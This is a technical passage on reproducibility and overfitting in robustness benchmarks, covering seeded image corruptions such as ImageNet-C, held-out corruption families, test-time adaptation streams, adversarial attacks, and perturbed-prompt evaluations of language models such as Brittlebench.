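Results can also depend on the hardware. PyTorch doesn't guarantee that a CPU and a GPU will produce the same results from the same seed, so moving the corruption step to the GPU may change every draw. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations can also change the answer. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0, but $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1.

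Most rounding differences are tiny, but NumPy warns that a difference between processors can occasionally affect the rest of a random sequence. This could happen when an algorithm rejects some candidate numbers and tries again. If rounding changes one of those decisions, one processor draws an extra number and all its later draws shift. With keyed seeding, this affects only the rest of the current image, because the next image starts from its own key.

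The clean image can differ too. Two JPEG decoders may round pixel values differently, and TensorFlow's code for regenerating ImageNet-C changed the order of cropping and resizing between versions.

Drawing new noise of the same kind should barely change a score on 50,000 images, but changing how the program prepares or saves the images can affect the score far more, as the JPEG mismatch in ImageNet-C showed.

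### What to publish

To let others regenerate its corruptions, a paper should publish:

- the version of the clean dataset, the identifiers of the examples, and the exact order of decoding, resizing, cropping and corrupting
- the corruption code, with the settings for every family and severity
- the master seed and the recipe for the keys, including the order and format of the items, the hash function and the number of bits
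- the name of the generator and the method that turns its output into noise
- the versions of all libraries, including the image decoder, and whether the corruption ran on a CPU or a GPU
- the number format of the pixels and, if the program saved the images, the file format and its quality setting
- for training, how the program numbered the epochs and chose the family, severity and draw number each time

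When one seed controls the whole pipeline, a paper needs to include more details for readers to reproduce its corruptions. The Albumentations documentation lists the data loader's seed, the number of workers, whether the workers keep running between epochs, the sampling method, the batch size and the order of the dataset.

Checksums of the corrupted pixels let others verify that they have regenerated the images exactly. At 32 bytes each, checksums for all 3.75 million images in ImageNet-C would take 120 MB, compared with about 564 GB for the uncompressed images. But changing one pixel by one level gives a different checksum, so a mismatch could come from harmless rounding or from a different random draw. Comparing against a few stored sample images would show which had happened. Rounding typically changes some pixels by one level out of 256, while a new draw of Gaussian noise would change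 pixels by more than 20 levels on average, even at ImageNet-C's lowest severity.

For some corruptions, a paper can publish the random decisions themselves. Albumentations can record the position of a crop or the strength of a colour change and apply it again later. Such a record takes little space and doesn't depend on how a library generates random numbers. For Gaussian noise, the record would have to contain the whole noise array, so it saves no space.

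Stored files are still better when many laboratories will compare models on the same draws for years, especially if the differences between models are small. They are also safer when the corruption code depends on software that is hard to install, as the motion blur and snow functions of ImageNet-C did. They are necessary when no seed controls the corruption, for example when people typed the errors by hand or when the prompts were reworded by an online language model that its owner can change or withdraw.

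## Overfitting to a fixed benchmark, and keeping training and test corruptions apart

When many laboratories compare models on the same stored files for years, scores can rise faster than the models improve. A model may fit the particular random draws in the files. Its training data may include the corruption families in the test, or very similar ones. Researchers may also keep whichever methods happen to score well on those families. Testing on fresh draws prevents only the first of these problems.

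That is also the smallest of the three problems on a large benchmark. Suppose a researcher tests 100 equally good models on ImageNet-C and publishes the best result. The best of 100 results is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Since the corruption draws contribute a standard error of only about 0.03 points, they would raise the winner's score by less than 0.1 points.

Training on the tested families of corruption can raise scores far more. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of six artificial distortions and measured how much a large vision transformer gained from fine-tuning on about 336,000 ImageNet training photographs distorted in the same ways. The test photographs come from ImageNet's validation set, so neither the pictures nor the random draws of the distortions applied to them had appeared in training.

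| Distortion | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of small pictures | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Digital glitches | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes on top | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers on top | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| None | 99.8 | 99.2 |

The average over the six distortions rose from 57% to 88%. Fresh draws of the same distortions would give practically the same score, because the network learned the distortions and not particular instances of them. (Li and colleagues ran the experiment to show that the test is solvable, and ask others not to train on it.)

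### Augmentations that resemble the test

Researchers who follow ImageNet-C's rule against training on its corruptions usually remove the test families from their augmentation and keep the rest. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that this may not be enough. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, using one simple kind of change for each network and overlaying several altered copies of each picture. Overlaid copies that are slightly shifted look much like a blurred picture. Although none of the networks trained on motion blur, those trained on shifted, sheared or rotated copies did much better on it than a network trained on clean images. Colour changes didn't help.

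To measure such similarities, they used the last hidden layer of an ordinary trained network, $g$, as a description of an image. They described a transformation $t$ by the average change it makes there:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[g(t(x)) - g(x)\big]$$

The *minimal sample distance* between an augmentation and a corruption is then

$$d = \min_{a \in A}\big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\rVert$$

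where $A$ is a sample of 100,000 outcomes of the augmentation and the expectation is an average over 100 draws of the corruption. The formula uses the closest outcome instead of the average one because a network needs only a few similar examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

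They then trained a network on each of the 512 combinations of nine simple image changes. For 12 of the 15 families in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so augmentations closer to a corruption generally led to fewer errors on it. Brightness was one exception. Some similarities are hard to guess from the names. Patch Gaussian, for instance, is close to frosted glass blur, probably because that blur shuffles pixels at random and so acts more like noise.

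### Ten dissimilar corruptions

If a method does well on ImageNet-C because its augmentation resembles the benchmark's corruptions, it should do worse on corruptions unlike them. To test this, Mintun and colleagues built 30 new families of corruptions and kept the ten that differed most from ImageNet-C in the feature space they used. They set the severities so that an ordinary network would make about as many mistakes as on ImageNet-C, and fixed the selection method before looking at how other training methods did. The resulting set, ImageNet-C̄ ("C-bar"), includes checkerboards, sparkles and several unusual kinds of noise.

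The last column below, calculated from their results, gives the share of each method's improvement over ordinary training that remains on the new set.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on C-bar (%) | Improvement that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | |
| AutoAugment (an automatically chosen mix of image changes) | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65% |
| Stylized-ImageNet (pictures repainted in other styles) | 52.4 | 55.8 | 33% |
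| AugMix (blended copies with simple changes) | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13% |
| Adversarial noise training (ANT) | 48.8 | 53.9 | 41% |
| DeepAugment (pictures passed through altered networks) | 46.6 | 51.0 | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55% |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian are practically tied on ImageNet-C but 4.2 points apart on C-bar. JPEG compression can't explain this, because Mintun and colleagues applied all the corruptions in memory. Nor is C-bar simply harder. They also tested five networks that owe their robustness mainly to other things, such as more training data or a different architecture, and three of the five made fewer mistakes on C-bar. (The last three rows of the table use downloaded networks with different training settings, so their percentages are rougher.)

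Most of the remaining improvement comes from a few of the ten corruption families. AugMix lowers the error by 25 points on one kind of speckle but by only 0.1 on sparkles. If that speckle and the checkerboard are excluded, AutoAugment has an error of 57.3% and Patch Gaussian 57.2%, barely below the 57.4% of ordinary training.

Mintun and colleagues suggest treating corruption robustness as a second learning problem, in which the augmentations are the training set and the corruption families are the test set. ImageNet-C then has only 15 test examples, and C-bar has ten. If we treat C-bar's families as a random sample of possible corruptions, AugMix's improvement of 5.3 points has a standard error of 2.6. The families aren't a random sample, so this standard error is only a rough guide, but it is dozens of times the uncertainty from the stored draws. Adding families would therefore tell us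 far more about how a model handles unfamiliar corruptions than adding draws would.

### What noise training carries over

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, make the best case that training on one family of corruptions can help with others. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on clean ImageNet photographs and trained it further, adding fresh Gaussian noise to half the images in each batch. Noise with a standard deviation of about 0.5 worked best, and this is stronger than any Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. The table gives accuracies on the stored files, and its last column is calculated from the other two.

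| Training | All 15 families (%) | Without the 3 noise families (%) | Noise families only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2 | 42.3 | 27 |
| AugMix | 48.3 | 50.4 | 40 |
| Gaussian noise, strength 0.5 | 49.4 | 47.1 | 59 |
| Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C's five strengths | 49.2 | 45.2 | 65 |

Noise training beats AugMix by about a point when the score includes the noise families, but loses by more than three points when they are excluded. It still gains 4.8 points over ordinary training on blur, weather and digital corruptions, none of which it trained on. That is about half its gain on the full score.

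Matching the test exactly was the worse choice, because the network trained at ImageNet-C's own five strengths did best on the noise families but gained only 2.9 points on the others. Rusak and colleagues chose the strength of 0.5 by its accuracy on ImageNet-C, so they also tuned their method on the test. Luck can't account for a gain of almost 5 points, but a different set of corruptions might favour a different strength.

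The results also qualify Ford and colleagues' finding by showing that JPEG compression doesn't always undo noise training. Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network scored only about 40% on stored Gaussian noise, while Rusak and colleagues' network scored about 59% on the three stored noise families. The stronger noise, the clean images in every batch and the pretrained starting point may all have helped Rusak and colleagues' network.

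In *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations*, Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100. Each network saw a single type of corruption, applied to half its training images. Training on a corruption improved accuracy on that corruption but could lower it on clean images and other corruptions. Zoom blur was the best choice on average, but it still lowered accuracy on clean images and on images with changed brightness.

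Their own method multiplies the network's weights by random numbers close to 1 during training and leaves the images unchanged. Compared with dropout, an older method that randomly switches off units, it lowered a ResNet-50's error by 3.1 points on ImageNet-C and 2.9 on C-bar. The gain on ImageNet-C is much smaller than AugMix's, but the gain on C-bar is almost as large as the one on ImageNet-C. This fits Mintun and colleagues' explanation, since the method adds no training images that resemble the corruptions in either test.

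### Families that count more than once

ImageNet-C's 15 families are not 15 separate tests. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measure how far robustness to one corruption brings robustness to another. Let $R_c^m$ be the accuracy of model $m$ under corruption $c$ divided by its clean accuracy. Model $m_1$ trains on corruption $c_1$, model $m_2$ on $c_2$, and model $0$ on clean images only. The overlap is

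$$O = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1} - R_{c_2}^{0}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2} - R_{c_2}^{0}} + \frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2} - R_{c_1}^{0}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1} - R_{c_1}^{0}}\right)\right\}$$

Suppose an ordinary network keeps 50% of its clean accuracy under shot noise, a network trained on shot noise keeps 90%, and one trained on Gaussian noise keeps 86%. Training on Gaussian noise then gives a gain of 36 points, compared with 40 from training on shot noise itself, for a ratio of 0.9. If the ratio is 0.8 with the two noises swapped, the overlap is the average, 0.85. Two identical corruptions have an overlap of 1.

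The three noises overlap strongly, and most corruptions that damage texture also overlap, though less. The eight families that contribute most to the total overlap are the three noises, the four blurs and pixelation. A method that deals with damaged texture can therefore raise its score on more than half of the 15 families at once. Rusak and colleagues' noise training method, ANT, lowered the corruption error by 21 points on those eight families and by 5 on the other seven, so about five sixths of its total improvement came from the eight.

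Laugros and colleagues also found two plausible corruptions that overlap with none of the 15. One replaces the edges of a picture with a flat border, and the other covers a random square of it. ANT raised the corruption error on the border from 53% to 58%, and on the square from 63% to 71%. They suggest adding a corruption family to a benchmark only if it overlaps with none already there. Computing their overlap scores for ImageNet-C required 30 trained networks and two weeks on one GPU.

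### Held-out families, hidden seeds and replacement

A held-out corruption is a good test only if it differs enough from the training corruptions. Many researchers hold out ImageNet-C's four extra families. *BIRD* (2025), which transfers robustness from one network to another, trains the first network on the main families and tests the second on the extras. Mintun and colleagues consider the extras too similar to the main families. For example, the extras include speckle noise, but the main families already include Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. Mintun's distance measure can check for this with fairly little compute, because it needs one trained network instead of one for every family.

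Another option is to hold out severities. Marcianò, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Correction for Generalist Medical Image Segmentation*, train a network to repair faulty outlines of organs in medical scans. They damage correct outlines by shrinking or swelling them, adding stray blobs and deleting slices, and they draw new damage for each sample in every epoch. They train on three severities and reserve two stronger ones for testing. At the highest severity, the damaged outlines of four organs had Dice scores of only 0.11 to 0.31 (1 means perfect agreement with the correct outline), and the network still improved them.

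That tests more damage of the same kinds, which is easier to handle than unfamiliar damage. In a much harder test, Marcianò and colleagues also removed all ultrasound data from training and then gave the network faulty outlines of the heart in ultrasound images. The network made the outlines worse, lowering their average Dice score from 0.44 to 0.24. A network trained with ultrasound data raised it to 0.77.

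An organiser could also keep the random seed secret and test submitted models on unpublished draws. This would expose a model that had trained on the public test files, but would otherwise help very little on a benchmark as large as ImageNet-C. The organiser would have to run every model, and nobody else could check the results until the seed was released. Keeping whole families of corruptions secret would have about the same drawbacks and address a bigger problem. Even then, researchers who submitted many methods and kept those that scored best would slowly adapt to the hidden families.

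A benchmark may eventually need replacing. ImageNet-C was designed for networks trained only on fairly clean photographs, but many current models train on billions of images from the web. Li and colleagues easily found noisy, blurred and compressed pictures in LAION, a collection of web images. Because a high ImageNet-C score may reflect familiarity with the corruptions, they designed distortions that hardly ever occur online.

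Replacing a benchmark breaks the link with older results, so 58 models had to be tested again for LAION-C. Distortions that almost never occur on the web probably almost never occur in front of a camera either, so a good score on them is less direct evidence of robustness to rain or sensor noise. LAION-C is also a set of stored files, so its distortions will become familiar to models too if people train on it.

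### Streams for models that adapt during the test

*Test-time adaptation* keeps training a network on the unlabeled images it receives while in use. One method, Tent, adjusts the network to make it more confident in its answers. This can help when the weather changes, but over a long period the network may become confident in wrong answers.

A fixed test can be too short to reveal this. The usual test joins ImageNet-C's 15 corruption families at the highest severity into a sequence of 750,000 images. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark called Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), which generates streams of 7.5 million images. Each image gets two corruptions. The program gradually weakens one and strengthens the other in steps of a quarter of a severity level, choosing steps that keep the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 about constant. The table gives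 the same network's average accuracy under different adaptation methods.

| Adaptation method | Fixed sequence (%) | CCC, medium difficulty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 1.4 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 7.7 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 1.1 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 35.4 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 38.9 |

ETA looks like one of the best methods on the fixed sequence, but on the longer streams it ends up far below a network that doesn't adapt. RDumb, which does best on both, returns the network to its original state every 1,000 steps.

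Generated streams require a lot of computation. Press and colleagues tested more than 463 million corrupted images to calibrate the difficulty, and evaluating one method on all 27 streams of the full benchmark takes about 200 million images. *RDumb++* (2026) uses nine streams of a million images each, which takes far less computation but leaves less time for slowly developing failures to appear.

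The streams still use familiar families of corruptions, because they combine corruptions from ImageNet-C and its extras. They also reuse the 50,000 validation photographs, each about 150 times per stream, with different crops and flips. The draws aren't secret either, since *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) lists the three seeds (43, 44 and 45) that set the order of the corruptions.

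### Whether the scores still predict natural robustness

Even without overfitting, a benchmark score is useful mainly if it predicts how a model will do on naturally difficult images. In 2020, Taori and colleagues found at most a weak link between robustness to synthetic corruptions and natural robustness. They also found that some individual corruptions predicted natural robustness better than others, but none predicted it well on every natural test set. In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), Laugros and colleagues used overlaps between corruptions to choose sets that predicted natural robustness better than existing benchmarks did.

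In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) studied networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They compared the networks' scores under ImageNet-C's 15 families of corruption, at severity 3, with their scores on real photographs taken at night and in rain, snow and fog.

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation across networks |
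|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | Average of all conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The average across artificial corruptions is a fairly good guide to performance under real ones, but individual corruptions are unreliable. For example, artificial frost predicts performance in real fog better than artificial fog does.

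These correlations don't really contradict Taori and colleagues, because the two studies measure different things. Agnihotri and colleagues correlate raw scores, and a network that is better overall tends to do better on both kinds of image. Taori and colleagues first subtract the accuracy expected from a model's performance on clean images, then test whether the remainder on artificial corruptions predicts the remainder on natural ones. So an ImageNet-C score may help someone pick the better of two networks for bad weather, but be little help in judging whether a training method made a network more robust than its clean accuracy would suggest.

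There is little evidence from 2026. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compares ways of training vision transformers, using one frozen copy of ImageNet-C for every evaluation. The methods ranked differently on ImageNet-C than on natural test sets, but two of them were trained with only one seed, and the paper does not resolve the disagreement. Averaging over severities can hide further differences. *CNS-Bench* (2025) shows that model rankings under ImageNet-C's contrast corruption change with the severity of the corruption.

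### Attacks that have to be rerun

Storing the test images works for noise because noise doesn't depend on the model. An *adversarial perturbation* does, since a program computes it to make a particular model fail. A common method, projected gradient descent, starts from the clean image and repeats

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \delta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(h(x_k), y))\big)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel to increase the loss $L$ of model $h$. The program takes a small step of size $\delta$ in that direction, and $\Pi$ then brings the image back within a permitted distance of the original.

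Suppose a benchmark stored a picture of a dog altered to fool network A. Network B has different gradients, so it may well recognise the dog, but an attack computed against B might fool it with an equally small change. Stored attacks therefore tend to overstate the robustness of every model except the one used to produce them. Adversarial training, which trains a network on such images, has to compute new ones as the network changes. With ten steps per image, this multiplies the computation needed for training by about ten, according to *A Guide to Robust Generalization*.

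The usual solution is to fix the attack procedure and rerun it on each model. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* uses AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with three measures of the size of a change and a fixed limit for each. It trains its networks against attacks under only one of these measures, so attacks under the other two are held out.

Rusak and colleagues do something similar for noise. In adversarial noise training (ANT), a small second network learns to produce the noise that makes the classifier err most, while the classifier learns to resist it. To test the finished classifier, they train four noise networks against it from scratch. The table gives the typical amount of noise needed to cause a mistake.

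| Classifier | Gaussian noise | Noise learned against this classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.0 | 15.7 |
| Trained on Gaussian noise | 74.8 | 31.8 |
| ANT | 136.7 | 95.4 |

Each classifier fails at a lower noise level when the noise is tailored to it. Reusing the noise networks from ANT's training would have been a weaker test, because the classifier had already learned to resist them.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, uses both fixed and freshly generated test images. For common corruptions, it uses stored sets such as CIFAR-10-C, so every model receives the same images. For adversarial perturbations, it runs AutoAttack on each model, so the clean photographs, the attack and the size limit are the same for every model, but the altered images are not.

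Accuracy on stored noise estimates an average and can be too high or too low, while accuracy under attack is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. If AutoAttack reduces a model's accuracy to 50%, a stronger attack could lower the estimate to 40%, but no attack could raise it. A stored benchmark can therefore keep the same files for years, while an attack benchmark has to add stronger attacks when researchers find them.

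A good result against adversarial attacks doesn't imply a good result on common corruptions, or vice versa. Rusak and colleagues report that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 58.5% accuracy under a weak attack that reduced an ordinary ResNet-50 to 18.1%. On ImageNet-C, the adversarially trained network was less accurate than the ordinary one, scoring 29.1% compared with 39.2%.

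## Perturbed prompts in tests of language models

Researchers also test language models on corrupted *prompts*, the text that a model receives, and usually call the changes *perturbations*. As with photographs, a benchmark can store the altered prompts, or a program can alter clean ones during the test. Changing a single word in a prompt can change the correct answer, which noise on a photograph rarely does.

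### One question in four versions

The answer to every version below is 8.

| Version | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Original | A box holds 12 pens. Mia takes out a third of them. How many are left? |
| Typing error | A box holds 12 pens. Mia tskes out a third of them. How many are left? |
| Change of format | """""A box holds 12 pens. Mia takes out a third of them. How many are left?""""" |
| Rewording | There are 12 pens in a box. How many remain after Mia removes a third of them? |

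If a perturbation only adds quotation marks, a program can check it fully by deleting the added marks and comparing the result with the original prompt. A program can only partly check typing errors. It can keep them out of numbers, formulas and negations, and reject any that produce another real word, such as "form" for "from", but a person still has to judge whether a badly mangled sentence is readable.

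A person or another model has to check that a rewording keeps the prompt's meaning. If the last version had said that Mia removes three pens, the text would look almost the same, but the answer would be 9. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark that applies more than 30 kinds of automatic change to prompts for models that write computer code. One of the paper's own examples replaces "string", the programmer's word for a piece of text, with "chain". Human annotators judged that over 90% of the perturbed prompts kept their meaning.

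### Brittlebench

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, first released in March 2026) applied 15 perturbations to six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Six perturbations introduce typing errors, drop short words, add odd spacing, or split and merge words. Three put five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt. Three add context, such as a persona or an emotional plea, and three are rewordings by the language model GPT-4o.

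They tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six *open-weight* models (models anyone can download) from the Llama and Qwen3 families. The table gives some results for prompts without worked examples, averaged over the six tests, from the October 2026 revision. Negative numbers are gains.

| Model | Accuracy on original prompts (%) | Points lost to typing errors | To runs of extra spaces | To quotation marks | To free rewording |
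|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 4.3 | 6.5 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 1.2 | 16.5 | 0.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 43.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 21.6 | −3.2 |

The typing errors are severe, since by default each word has a 50% chance of getting one. Quotation marks barely change GPT-5's score but halve Llama3.1-8B's. Rewording lowers GPT-5's score and raises Llama's, so it can't simply have made the questions harder or easier for every model.

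Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason before answering raised its accuracy but made it only slightly more robust to perturbed prompts. On the word-level changes that lowered its accuracy most, the average drop shrank only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

Romanou and colleagues count a perturbation as keeping the meaning if the question still has the same answer and all the information needed to reach it. They had three experts check samples of the four riskiest changes to words, then used GPT-5 to check 2,400 altered questions. This second check found only five failures, such as one where the phrase "greater than" was split. GPT-5's judgments matched the experts' 94% of the time, so the true number could be somewhat higher, but these changes clearly spoil few questions.

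### What 12%, 63% and "half the variance" measure

Tran (2026), in *perturber*, cites three easily misread figures from Brittlebench's abstract: accuracy losses of up to 12%, reversed rankings of two models in 63% of cases, and up to half the variance in a model's performance explained by phrasing.

The 12% is the largest loss that a single perturbation caused in the April version of the paper, averaged over the six tests. Adding five line breaks at each end lowered the score of Qwen3-4B, with a few worked examples in the prompt, from 55.96% to 43.13%, a loss of 12.83 percentage points, or 23% of its original score. This was an extreme case, as the same model lost 2.5 points on average over all the perturbations. Combining two perturbations sometimes caused much larger losses, lowering Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU by up to about 45%.

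In the October revision, the same model *gains* 0.4 points from the same line breaks. The largest average loss over the six multiple-choice tests is now 27.3 points, for Qwen3-8B with quotation marks and worked examples. A change in scoring probably explains the differences between the versions. The April version compared the probabilities that open-weight models gave to each option, while the revision describes letting a model reason and then extracting the answer from a marked place in its output. With worked examples and quotation marks, Llama3.1-8B scores 10.7%, well below what guessing would score on tests that mostly offer four options. Many of its answers were probably missing or in the wrong format. The revision also covers HumanEval, a coding test, where changes to words made scores collapse almost completely because the models copied the errors into their programs.

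The 63% is the share of cases in which a single perturbation caused any change in the order of the six open-weight models on one test. Six models form 15 pairs, and one swapped pair is enough to change the order, so the share of pairs that swapped could be as low as 4%. Some of those models may also have been nearly tied.

The rank correlations are more informative. A correlation of 1 means the order is unchanged, and swapping two neighbours in a list of six gives 0.94. Without worked examples, the average correlation was 0.63 to 0.67 for quotation marks and line breaks, so the order changed substantially. With worked examples, splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave 0.95 to 0.96, equivalent to less than one swap of neighbours per test on average.

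"Half the variance" refers to the variance in individual right-or-wrong results, which is divided into differences between questions and differences between versions of the same question, as with the noisy photographs. Differences between versions accounted for roughly half the variance for most of the open-weight models and a little over a quarter for the commercial ones. For a model with 50% accuracy, a half would mean that two randomly chosen versions of a question get different results about a quarter of the time. It doesn't mean that half the gap between two models' scores comes from phrasing. Romanou and colleagues treat the figure as an upper bound because they ran each version only once, so ordinary variation between runs also counts as sensitivity to the prompt.

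### Whether perturbations are just noise

Most of that variance must come from answers that change in both directions, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Suppose half the versions of a test lowered a model's accuracy from 55% to 45%. That 10-point drop would account for only 1% of the variance in individual results. The rest would have to come from differences between questions and from answers that change in either direction.

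Tran reports that swapping easily confused words, such as "off" for "of", in ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions, lowered accuracy by an average of 0.85 points, or about 10 questions. Around 50 answers changed on each model, so roughly 30 became wrong and 20 became right.

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, conclude that perturbations act largely as arbitrary noise. They gave nine open-weight models 100 questions from each of six datasets. They tested each question in 24 versions that combined rewordings, random characters, different numbers of worked examples and different amounts of randomness in the model's answers. No single setting explained more than about 0.5% of the variance in individual results.

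Even a small share of this variance can hide a noticeable change in score. On RewardBench, where the effect was largest, 0.5% corresponds to scores that typically differ from their average by about 3 points. The analysis also pools nine models, so it would miss a perturbation that badly hurts only one or two, as Brittlebench's quotation marks do. "Arbitrary noise" therefore describes most individual flips fairly, but it is a poor description of some combinations of model and perturbation.

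The noise also affects some questions more than others. On IMDB, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, the models were right 95% to 97% of the time. For 81% to 94% of the reviews, they gave the same answer to all 24 versions. If errors had occurred at random, that share would have been only 33% to 54%. The changes were concentrated on a few borderline reviews.

Across all the models and datasets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues infer that robustness mostly comes with mastering a task and may need less separate attention. This is plausible for easy tasks, but two models with similar accuracy can still differ a lot in consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a percentage point of each other in accuracy, but one was consistent on 78% of the questions and the other on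 56%.

### Passing only if every version succeeds

An average score can hide these flips, so some benchmarks score the worst case. For each coding problem and each kind of perturbation, Wang and colleagues generate $s$ random versions of the prompt. The model gets credit for the problem only if the program it writes for each version passes the test cases.

If the model makes $n$ attempts at each version, let $r(x)$ be the number of attempts that succeed on all $s$ versions of problem $x$. Attempt 3, for instance, counts only if the third program for every version is correct. The score is then

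$$\mathrm{RP}_s@k = \mathbb{E}_x\left[1 - \binom{n - r(x)}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

This is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts, picked at random from the $n$, succeeds on every version. With one attempt, it is the share of problems passed. The *robust drop* is the relative fall from the ordinary score on the original prompts.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), a dissertation that reprints the study, shows that the measured drop grows with $s$. This is expected, because an extra version can turn a pass into a failure but not the reverse. The amount of testing grows in proportion to $s$, and Wang and colleagues recommend $s = 5$ as a compromise.

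Scores with different values of $s$ are therefore not comparable. Suppose model A solves 60 of 100 problems however they are worded, solves another 20 on 80% of wordings, and never solves the last 20. Model B always solves 65 and never solves the other 35. The expected scores are:

| Versions per problem, $s$ | Model A (%) | Model B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0 | 65.0 |
| 5 | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| 10 | 62.1 | 65.0 |
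| Unlimited | 60.0 | 65.0 |

For the 20 problems that depend on the wording, the chance of passing all five versions is $0.8^5 = 0.33$, which adds 6.6 problems to the 60. Two papers that tested A, one with $s = 10$ and the other with $s = 1$, would report scores 14 points apart. Even when both models are tested with the same $s$, its value can change which one scores higher, since A leads at $s = 5$ and B leads at $s = 10$. The measure is still used, for example in *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025), which tests a system that translates C programs into Rust.

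A worst-case score can also make other failures look like effects of the wording. If a model samples its answers at random and solves a problem on 80% of attempts, it will succeed on all five of five attempts only 33% of the time, even with the same prompt. A fair comparison would also run the original prompt $s$ times.

Faulty perturbations add up in the same way. If one altered prompt in ten no longer described the right task, and the faults were spread evenly, only 59% of problems would have five correct versions. A perfect programmer could then score as low as 59%. The faults probably cluster in a few kinds of perturbation, such as synonym swaps, and this clustering would lower the overall score less.

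### perturber and shared definitions

Two studies can both report results for "typos" even though one alters half the words and the other a single letter. Tran's perturber, released by IBM Research in October 2026, is meant to prevent this. It defines 68 perturbations in 11 families, and each call applies one of them. The service is *stateless*, meaning it keeps no information between calls. Applying two perturbations takes two calls, and their order matters. Capitalising each word of "hello world" and then merging the words gives "HelloWorld", while merging first gives "Helloworld".

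For most perturbations, the program resets its random-number generators before every call, so the output depends only on the text, the perturbation, its settings and the seed. These perturbations gave identical results in repeated tests. The default seed is zero, so a researcher who never changes it gives every question the same random numbers, and the typing errors may fall in similar places throughout the test. Computing a separate seed for each question from a key avoids this.

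The guarantee doesn't cover rewordings and other changes that a language model generates, so researchers who want to reuse them have to store them.

Tran also checked whether the perturbations preserve meaning. A language model compared 313 pairs of original and altered texts, and a separate measure recorded how much each text had changed, so that nearly identical pairs wouldn't count as strong evidence. Through these checks, Tran found and fixed two defects in the perturbation code. All changes to formatting and padding passed, as did 74% of the changes to words.

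That 74% is not directly comparable with the 99.8% in Brittlebench because the two judges applied different criteria. Brittlebench's judge checked whether a question still had the same answer, while Tran's checked whether two texts meant the same. Tran's rates are also rough because the test used only six original texts. The judge can be too lenient, for example accepting a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France".

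Shared definitions let two studies apply the same change to the same text, but their robustness scores are not comparable if they use different questions, settings, seeds or ways of reading the model's answer. For example, Brittlebench's line-break perturbation and the model tested had the same names in both versions of the paper, but the result changed from a 12.8-point loss to a 0.4-point gain.

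### Stored prompts that leak, and generated prompts that drift

Storing the altered prompts gives every model the same wording and means people have to check each prompt only once. But published text can end up in training data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measures the effect by training a model on three copies of six benchmarks mixed into about 10,000 clean examples. The contaminated model averaged 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for a model trained on 15,000 clean examples. This 10.8-point gain is larger than most of the losses Brittlebench measures.

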